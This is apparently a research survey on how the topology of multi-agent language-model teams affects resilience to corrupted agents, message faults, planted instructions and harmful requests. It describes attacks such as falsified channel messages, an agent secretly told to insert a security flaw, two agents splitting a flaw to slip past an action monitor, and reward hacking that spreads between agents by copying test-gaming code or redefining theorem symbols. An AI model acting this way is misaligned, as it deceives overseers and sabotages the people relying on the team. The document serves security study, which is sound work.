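Unforgeable signatures remove the $3f$ limit, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said. They would help less in a team of language models because, as Li and colleagues point out, authentication can prove who sent a message and that it arrived unchanged, but not that its content is true.

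### Why language-model agents do not fit the limits

In NetSafe, a single liar did more damage to a complete graph than to a chain on factual questions, although the complete graph should be safer according to the classical limits. Those limits apply only when honest agents follow a fixed procedure for passing on and counting messages. Language-model agents read one another's arguments and may change their answers. A complete graph of seven agents can tolerate two traitors, but if one liar persuades two others, three agents are spreading the false answer and the guarantee no longer applies.

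The limits also assume a maximum number of faulty agents, which is hard to justify when agents make the same mistakes. If seven agents each err independently on 10% of questions, more than two of them will be wrong on 2.6% of questions. If all seven run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, that figure rises to 10%. Separate routes have a similar weakness, since two colleagues who read the same false web page will pass on the same error.

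Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the honest generals agree. If an honest commander is wrong, a procedure that works perfectly will lead every honest general to make the same mistake.

The classical limit concerns what a team can guarantee against the worst possible traitors, and the test by Zheng and colleagues does not challenge it. They report that language-model teams often exceed the limit, because teams of seven still reached right answers when six members were "malicious", but these six were weaker models answering in good faith. On the maths questions, the agents in the complete graph were already right 63% of the time before any discussion, so most of the "traitors" must have been answering correctly.

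The test does show that links can spread a good answer. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, discussion raised the agents' accuracy from 27% to 74% in the complete graph but only from 23% to 46% in the chain. On maths, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% in the complete graph and to 69% in the chain. The test used so few questions that the smaller differences may be noise.

### Listening to the most confident neighbour

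Zheng and colleagues then tried giving more influence to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident than it is. The team then chooses the answer $r$ whose supporters have the highest average confidence. If $A_r$ is the set of agents supporting $r$ and $C_i$ is the confidence of agent $i$, the team's answer is

$$\arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{|A_r|} \sum_{i \in A_r} C_i$$

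The number of supporters only breaks ties, so unlike in a majority vote, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with a confidence of 0.90.

They measured confidence in two ways. The first was to ask each agent for a number between 0 and 1. The second was to train a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether its answer was right. With the classifier, the team's answer was right on every question in every topology, despite six weak agents out of seven. The accuracy of the individual agents depended on the topology:

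| Topology | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 14% | 100% |
| Star with the strong agent as hub | 14% | 100% |
| Tree, layered or random graph | 14% | 57% |
| Chain | 14% | 43% |
| Star with the strong agent on a leaf | 14% | 29% |

These percentages are all sevenths. At first, one agent in seven is right, and at the end, that agent and its direct neighbours are right. An agent inside the chain has two neighbours, so three of the seven end up right, while an agent on a leaf of the star is linked only to the hub, so two end up right. The extra link therefore led to one more corrected agent. If a corrupted agent had received the highest confidence score, its false answer would have spread just as far.

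The agents' own confidence ratings were a much poorer guide. They helped on maths, where the complete graph's final accuracy was 90%, compared with 81% through ordinary discussion. On the harmless questions that sound dangerous, its final accuracy was only 30%, compared with 74% through ordinary discussion. In the star with a weak hub, accuracy fell from 17% to 4%. A real attacker could make this worse by always reporting full confidence. The classifier is harder to fool in this way, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for closed models.

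### A second path for a damaged message

The strongest evidence that an extra link protects a team comes from ordinary faults, not attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested a "Flat" workflow, which adds a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker to their chain, bypassing the verifier. When a message was lost, late, stale, incomplete or altered, Flat completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for a hierarchical workflow in which a supervisor both directs the worker and makes the decision.

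Nearly all of this advantage appeared when the fault struck the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent:

| Message affected | Fault | Flat's lead in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the work | lost | at most 0.5 points |
| Observation returned from a tool or website | lost | at most 0.7 points |
| Observation returned from a tool or website | altered | at most 0.3 points |
| Worker's evidence | lost | about 66.5 points |
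| Worker's evidence | altered | 41.3 to 42.3 points |

The extra link carries a second copy of the evidence from the worker to the decision-maker. If the verifier's copy goes missing, the decision-maker still receives the other one. The link doesn't help if the request never reaches the worker, because the worker then has no evidence to send.

The 53.0% figure depends heavily on this choice of faults. Five of the six fault conditions affected the worker's evidence, where Flat has a second path. Flat's lead would probably have been much smaller if the faults had been spread evenly over the workflow. The scoring also made the other workflows look worse than their answers alone would, because some tasks required the decision to rest on complete evidence. In one run, the team gave the right answer but failed because three required evidence fields were missing.

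The extra link would be much less useful against a corrupted worker. In the experiment, the worker was honest and the direct link carried a copy made before the fault. A corrupted worker could send the same false claim along both paths, so the decision-maker would see two matching reports.

In a further test, a second path to the evidence helped only when that path was uncorrupted. Zhou and colleagues added a safeguard that checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent, then ran each workflow 18 times under each condition. When corruption affected only the first delivery, the safeguard raised the sequential workflow from 0 successes to 18. When corruption also affected the replacement evidence, the sequential workflow failed every time, while Flat succeeded every time through its direct link. When corruption affected all the paths, both workflows failed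 every time.

A team can also recover lost data without going through another agent. In tasks on the administration pages of an online shop, the worker could sometimes look at a page again after an observation was lost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the team got another copy of the data in 82 of the 110 affected runs without the extra link, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

Even an uncorrupted second path did not always help. On software repair tasks, the Flat team failed every time the verifier received incomplete evidence, although the decision-maker had the full version from the worker. The extra link mostly prevented failures that an operator would have noticed. Silent failures, which give no immediate warning, were nearly as common with the link (16.6% of runs) as without it (17.6%).

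On the same set of faulted runs, switching to a Flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

### Divided facts and shared facts

Whether a second path exists depends on what information each agent has as well as on who can message whom. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of task. In customer service, five agents decide whether to approve a refund, exchange or repair, and each sees only the records it needs for its role; one has the customer's request, another the order database and another the company's policy. In software engineering, all the agents see the description of the function they must write. In debate, identical agents all receive the same question.

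The attack rewrites the messages on one channel to contain plausible but false information. For example, it might change the database agent's report so that the supervisor approves a refund it should deny. The experimenters attacked each channel in turn and counted how often a correct outcome became wrong.

In customer service, these attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and about 10% in a complete graph, where all five agents can message each other (Li and colleagues call this a mesh). In debate, the average success rate reached only 7%. A debating agent can check a false message by working out the answer again from the question, but a supervisor that has never seen the order database has nothing to check a false report against.

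The complete graph did better in customer service because the database agent could send its facts to several colleagues, and the attack altered only one of those messages. The 10% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from a corrupted agent. Corrupting a channel in a chain is much like corrupting the sender, because each sender has only one outgoing channel. In a complete graph of five agents, each sender has four, so a corrupted database agent could send the same false record to every colleague, and none would have the true one.

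The complete graph also withstood a stronger attack. In another customer-service test, attackers corrupted three channels at once and knew which two the defenders were guarding. They succeeded about 7% of the time in the complete graph but up to 97% in sparser topologies. But the three channels did not have to come from the same sender, so this test still does not show what a single lying agent could do.

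### Which channels to guard

A developer with a limited budget might first guard the channels that carry facts the team cannot get elsewhere. Li and colleagues propose MESA, a method that ranks channels without records of attacks. It combines six measures of the graph, such as how many shortest routes use a channel and whether there is a way around it, with two tests of the working team. One test removes the channel, and the other replaces its messages with empty filler. If accuracy falls, the team probably needs what the channel carries. A channel's final score is the average of its ranks on all eight measures.

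In customer service, the top 10% of channels in this ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random and 39.6% for a perfect ranking. The random figure exceeds 10% partly because a defender must guard whole channels. A five-agent chain has only four, so guarding even one covers 25% of them.

When Li and colleagues put a detector on the 20% of channels they ranked highest, it prevented 32.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 14.0% when they chose the channels at random. Putting the detector on every channel prevented only 34.0%, so most of these attacks would get through however many channels a developer guarded with it. Guarding every channel also lowered the team's accuracy in the absence of an attack to 90.9%, compared with 93.3% when the detector guarded only the top-ranked 20%.

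These results come from ten combinations of model and topology, and the 95% intervals for ranked placement (21% to 44%) and random placement (0% to 29%) overlap. In software engineering, where every agent had the task description, the top-ranked channels covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than randomly chosen channels. No small group of channels stood out because there were so many ways to recover the facts.

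### Shared pools and group chats

A shared record gives every agent easy access to its teammates' work, including a corrupted teammate's. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with three others in medical teams of five GPT-4o agents. They gave the teams 5,000 harmful medical requests written to look innocent, on topics such as misuse of medicines and medical fraud. In the attacked teams, one randomly chosen agent had instructions to invent citations, fabricate evidence and falsely claim that professionals agreed with it.

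Another language model graded the safety of the responses from 0 to 90, using the American Medical Association's ethical principles. These are the averages for complete responses after one round:

| Arrangement | Intact team | With a corrupted agent | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 82.8 | 80.6 | 2.7% |
| Layers | 77.8 | 74.3 | 4.5% |
| Centralized, with a leader | 75.6 | 71.8 | 5.0% |
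| Shared pool | 76.2 | 68.9 | 9.6% |

Chen and colleagues report a loss of 3.6% for the centralized team, based on an average score of 72.9 under attack. But the two scores they averaged, 73.5 and 70.1, have a mean of 71.8, which makes the loss 5.0%. With this correction, the centralized team has the third-smallest loss instead of the second-smallest. It also ranked third when the grader read only the first 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) of each response.

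The decentralized team and the shared pool make the most useful comparison because neither has a leader and the grader scored the whole discussion in both. The shared pool lost more than three times as much as the decentralized team. Chen and colleagues attribute the pool's larger loss to its open sharing, and they credit redundancy and isolation for the decentralized team's resilience. The comparison with the centralized team is less direct because the grader scored only the leader's verdict there.

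After three rounds of discussion, the centralized team's loss had grown to 18.7%, while the decentralized team's stayed between 2% and 3%. A leader who hears a persistent liar for several rounds may become less reliable, and the team has no vote to offset the leader's decision. In *Corrupting Ties*, by contrast, voting kept some changes in individual agents' answers from altering the team's decision.

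Larger teams also lost less. The shared pool's loss fell from 13.4% with three agents to 8.4% with six. Some improvement is expected, because the single corrupted agent made up a sixth of the larger team instead of a third.

In *Designing Generative Multi-Agent Systems for Collective Intelligence and Resilience*, a master's thesis at MIT, Dao (2025) also found that larger groups were more accurate and more resilient but processed more text. Group chat was highly vulnerable to malicious agents, while three other arrangements offered some protection. Two of these were Reflexion, in which agents normally criticize and revise their own work, and crowdsourcing, in which a team usually collects separate answers before combining them.

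The third arrangement was a blackboard, which is normally a shared workspace that all agents can read and write to. That sounds much like the shared pool that did worst in the medical tests. The two results can both be right, because shared workspaces can differ in important ways, such as whether agents write down their own answers before they read a liar's entry and whether the team has a way to remove bad entries.

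### When bad behavior looks successful

A corrupted agent can also influence its peers by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents would cheat after seeing that a colleague had. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code specially designed to pass the faulty test.

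In the main experiments, all the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating could spread without any agent believing anything false, because the record contained a method that worked and the label suggested that the system approved of it.

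Rejecting the cheat did not remove its influence. In one test, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. This suggests that an orchestrator that filters workers' output may be much more effective if it keeps bad answers away from other workers than if it only marks them as bad, though Vaid did not test removal.

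A link that spreads cheating with one model can be harmless with another. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where an agent's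 neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbour. Cheating increased over time, so agents in later rounds were more likely to have such a neighbour, but they had also seen more failed attempts. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The experiments that changed only one feature of the record are better evidence that agents copy one another. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

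The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which the corruption was not planted. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

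### Warnings travel along the same links

The links that spread cheating can also spread objections. In half of the networks that Vaid built, 64 planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Three rounds after the first cheat was visible, 12% of the agents cheated, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In a smaller test with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

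A warning in the team chat did little good once the cheat had been accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

Where the warning appeared also mattered. In one test, an honest agent put a note in the shared record, above its own code, but 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. In another test, where the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18.

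## Does any ranking hold across tasks, models and kinds of attack?

No published ranking of topologies has held across tasks, models and kinds of attack. The order can reverse when the task changes. Some rankings are stable across models when the task and the attack stay the same. For example, Zhou and colleagues found their Flat workflow far ahead with all three models they tested, but only against faults in messages.

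The clearest reversals in ranking come from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), in which a malicious user gives harmful requests to teams of honest agents. Because no agent is corrupted, the study tests whether a topology has a fixed effect on safety, not how well a team withstands a corrupted member.

### Harmful requests to honest teams

The requests came from three existing test sets: 100 browser tasks involving harms such as phishing and fraud, 44 desktop tasks that included harassment and forged identity documents, and 160 code-generation tasks that involved writing malicious programs. Hagag and colleagues also gave the teams harmless tasks, to see whether safer teams were simply less capable.

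They compared 13 configurations. One is a single agent with all the tools. Six are stars, of which three have one executor and differ in how it receives its work, and the other three have two, three and four specialists. The others are a chain of four specialists, a mesh of four specialists, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents can see more of their own or each other's past work. The mesh is a complete graph, because any agent can hand work to any other.

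Each run has one of four outcomes:

- The team refuses while planning.
- An agent refuses after work has been handed out.
- The team takes some harmful actions but does not complete the task.
- The team completes the harmful task.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o, the study's main model, which is now old. Every team has four specialists, and the star team also has an orchestrator.

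| Environment | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Code generation | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star did worst in the browser and best of the three teams in code generation, while the chain came second in the browser and last in code generation. The gap between star and chain is unlikely to be due to chance in either environment. The desktop ranking is much weaker evidence, because the star completed only four tasks, the chain seven and the mesh six. The star's lead over the mesh in code generation is also small, at five tasks out of 160.

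In the browser, changing how a star divided its work affected the share of harmful tasks completed more than switching between the star, chain and mesh in the table. A star completed 3% of the harmful tasks when the orchestrator gave a single executor one step at a time, and 38% when it directed two specialists. So even within one environment, knowing that a team is a star is little help in predicting how many harmful tasks it will complete.

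"Chain" may be misleading here too. Hagag and colleagues describe a fixed order with no backtracking but also list the chain's control as round robin. In the browser, the order is click, fill, scroll, navigate. The agents could not fill in an email and then click "send" in a single pass, so they probably took repeated turns.

### How much of the request each agent sees

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the risk depends on how much of the original request each agent can see. In the star, a specialist sees only the orchestrator's latest instruction, such as to type an address into a box, which by itself looks harmless. In the mesh, every agent can see the goal and refuse it. This fits the browser results, where GPT-4o refused 78% of the requests during planning in the mesh and 45% in the star.

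Poor general performance alone does not explain why the mesh completed so few harmful tasks in the browser. It completed 81.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with more than 95% for the other teams. But when its agents could see each other's full history, it completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and still only 8% of the harmful ones.

In code generation, the chain's order (design, code, review, test) resembles ordinary engineering, so a malicious request may look like a normal specification by the time it reaches the later agents. The chain refused only 8.1% of requests during planning, compared with 25.6% for the star.

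The lack of early refusals cannot account for the whole gap, however. Among requests that got past planning, the chain completed 46% and the star 24%:

$$\frac{42.5}{100-8.1} = 46\% \qquad \frac{17.5}{100-25.6} = 24\%$$

If the chain had completed only 24% of the requests it accepted, its overall rate would have been about 22%, not far above the star's. Most of the difference between the two therefore arose after planning.

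Other results fit the visibility account poorly. Agents in the mesh could also see the whole goal in code generation, but the mesh did no better than the star. The star's specialists saw only fragments, yet refusals after planning stopped 31.9% of the requests in the star, more than in the chain or the mesh. When every agent in the star had access to the full history of actions and reasoning, which should have revealed more of the request, harmful completion rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in code generation.

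The experiment cannot isolate the effect of visibility because other things changed with it. The star has five agents and the other teams have four. Each browser specialist has one kind of action, while several coding specialists can run Python and so do more of a task alone. A cleaner test would keep the team, tools and order of work fixed and change only which agents receive the original request.

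### How much depends on the model?

All six models ran in the browser environment, and they differed far more than the topologies did. These are the shares of harmful tasks completed:

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
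| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any browser configuration, so topology could make almost no difference. Topology mattered for the weaker models, but its effect varied. The star was clearly worst for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, while for Llama 70B the mesh was just as bad as the star.

Small differences between the safer models mean little because scoring errors could explain them. Language models did the scoring, and a check of 10% of the previously unreviewed logs found a 7% discrepancy rate. Hagag and colleagues corrected the errors they found, but similar ones may remain in the unchecked logs.

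GPT-5.4 was less safe on the desktop. It completed 6.8% of the harmful tasks in the star and mesh, 11.4% in the chain and 15.9% in two of the stars with a single executor. Working alone, it refused more of these tasks than GPT-4o did but also completed more, five compared with two. It was better at using a desktop, completing 42% of the harmless tasks compared with GPT-4o's 2%. The harmful completion rate therefore depends on ability as well as willingness, and a more capable model can look less safe just because it succeeds at more of the tasks it attempts.

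Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that topology determines a team's safety and that better models do not fix the problems it causes. Their honest agents decide whether to approve made-up credit applications. Four agents, in roles such as regulator and risk manager, either decide in sequence or give separate opinions to a judge. In the sequence, approval rates depended heavily on which role went first. Small models corrected about 20% of earlier errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters corrected fewer than 0.1% and agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time.

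That is a concern for chains, because a later agent that never disagrees cannot correct errors. But four copies of a strong model may agree because each would have made the same decision alone. Larger models were also better at fixing errors in the chain that McAllister and colleagues tested, where a reviewer had to look for bugs and the program had a right answer.

Some of the credit results also show that the model matters. With a judge, teams running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model approved about 95% of applicants with low credit scores, compared with 75% for teams running on the 70-billion-parameter version. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety does not depend on scale.

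### Does a safe model stay safe when it is corrupted?

A model's refusal rate for harmful user requests does not necessarily predict whether it will sabotage a team or notice a saboteur. An agent that refuses such a request has noticed something wrong with the request itself. If an agent is corrupted through its instructions, the order to do harm comes from a source it normally obeys, and its teammates see only the resulting work.

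*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, tested both situations with GPT-5.4. A star team completed 3% of harmful browser requests. When the agents were fixing bugs in a shared piece of software and one had secret instructions to add a security flaw, the attack succeeded in 72% of 50 runs. The 95% intervals are 1% to 8.5% and 58% to 83%, so the gap is too large to be noise.

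Some of the gap may come from the difference in tasks. But in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, star teams running on GPT-5.4 completed none of the 160 requests for malicious programs, so it's unlikely that the model is simply less careful about code.

*ORBIT* counts an attack as successful if a judge finds that at least one agent, which can be the corrupted one, fully carried it out. The 72% therefore mostly measures how often GPT-5.4 obeyed its corrupted instructions, not how well the honest agents resisted. An attacker who alters messages or brings in a different model would not need that obedience. The coding tests also used only a star topology, so they cannot show whether another topology would have contained the damage.

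Defences did not carry over between attacks either. A monitor that checked each action lowered the success rate of one corrupted agent from 72% to 12%. When two corrupted agents each added a harmless-looking half of the flaw, their success rate was 30% with or without the monitor. Adding a security warning to the agents' instructions cut harmful completion in the browser from 36% to 7% for Qwen3-235B, but had no clear effect on the corrupted coding agent.

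*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well honest agents resist a planted falsehood. The researchers put a false fact into one agent's context and counted how many later responses endorsed it or relied on it. The rate was 17.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% with Qwen-3.5-35B and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. So the choice of model matters when a member is misinformed, as it did with the planted answers in *Corrupting Ties*.

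But the best model depended on the kind of failure. In another test, agents had to pass a marked piece of information through the team. Qwen-3.5-35B did best, passing it an average of 94.0% of the possible distance, compared with 80.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. Mazumder and colleagues found that topology explained 7% to 40% of the variation in this distance. They trace much of the loss to agents that receive conflicting reports from several colleagues and drop the one with less support. This cannot happen in a simple chain.

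The 7% to 40% figure applies to lost information, not to the spread of falsehoods. Each task was also written for a particular topology, so some of the effect may come from the tasks, even though Mazumder and colleagues balanced their subject and difficulty. The task also made a large difference in Li and colleagues' tests of message attacks.

The most vulnerable topology can also change with the model under attack. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the star, the chain and a branching graph without loops each had the highest attack success rate for at least one model. The differences between topologies shrank once the attack was optimized, so testing with a weak attack may exaggerate how much topology matters.

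### A ranking that survives a change of model

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, found a much more consistent ranking. They tested whether an instruction planted in outside material could spread through a team to an agent with no outside contact and make that agent act on it. The attacker wanted either a harmful action, such as deleting a file, or a harmless action unrelated to the task. The table shows their attack success rates, averaged over three models and three software frameworks.

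| Topology | Harmful action | Unrelated action |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| Tree | 56.9% | 65.1% |
| Ring | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| Chain | 49.0% | 58.9% |
| Mesh | 48.0% | 54.9% |

The star had the highest average and the tree the second highest for all three models and both goals. The full order was the same in five of the six combinations of model and goal. The exception was GPT-4o with harmful actions, where the mesh came third and the chain had the lowest rate.

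Liang and colleagues attribute the ranking to hubs, which pass an instruction on with little loss. In chains and meshes, more agents may reword or filter it along the way. The same doubt applies here as in NetSafe, because changing the topology probably also changed the distance from the point of entry to the target.

The stable ranking also comes from a single method of attack. When Kavathekar and colleagues compromised an agent directly, orchestrated teams did slightly better than the alternatives, although the orchestrated teams ran on Magentic-One, one of the three frameworks Liang and colleagues tested.

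Even the ranking of models may depend on the attack. GPT-4o had the lowest average success rate for harmful actions, at 46%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest, at 62%. But in the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-4o teams completed far more harmful tasks than teams running on Claude Sonnet 4. Part of this reversal may come from differences between the two Claude versions.

### Can a resilient topology be reused?

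Instead of comparing standard topologies, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, trained a language model to design new ones. Their teams have 10 to 20 agents, a limit on the number of links, three rounds of answers and a majority vote at the end. In each round, every agent has the same probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

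$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

$R$ is 1 if random answers never lower the team's accuracy, and 0.5 if accuracy falls in a straight line to zero. Zhou, Liu and colleagues estimate it from six error rates between 0 and 1.

Because the formula divides by the intact score, a poor team can look resilient. On an exam with ten options per question, random guessing scores about 10%. A team that falls steadily from 80% to 10% has an $R$ of 0.56, while one that falls steadily from 20% to 10% has an $R$ of 0.75, although it is never more accurate than the first team.

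The method first designs the graph, then rewrites each agent's prompt to suit that agent's place in the graph. The table compares the method's resilience scores with those of three others, for teams of ten agents and ten links, all running on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | Graph | Prompts | Maths | Exam questions | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMAS | designed | optimized | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
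| GPTSwarm | designed | optimized | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.768 |
| OPRO | random | optimized | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.661 |
| G-Designer | designed | not optimized | 0.490 | 0.456 | 0.707 |

On maths and exam questions, a random graph with good prompts scored close to ResMAS and far above G-Designer, which designs only the graph. On chess, G-Designer beat the random graph. The relative value of topology and prompts therefore depended on the task, although G-Designer's low scores may also be due to graphs that left some agents unconnected.

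Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested whether the results would transfer to other tasks and models. They used the trained designer, without further training, to make graphs for the HumanEval programming exercises, and they moved existing graphs to teams running on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. ResMAS still outperformed the other graph-design methods in both tests.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that one topology is resilient everywhere. The designer transferred to HumanEval by making new graphs for that task. The graphs stayed the same when the model changed, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues optimized the prompts again for each model, so some of the advantage may have come from the new prompts. A stricter test would rank the same graphs on each task and model without changing the prompts.

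The designed graph that Zhou, Liu and colleagues print as an example has no hub and gives every agent the same number of links. They found that resilience generally rose with more agents and more links, whereas Yu and colleagues concluded from NetSafe that fewer links are safer. The kind of corruption may explain the disagreement. Random answers are rarely wrong in the same way, so extra agents and a vote help to cancel them out. It is harder to cancel out a persistent liar like the one in NetSafe.
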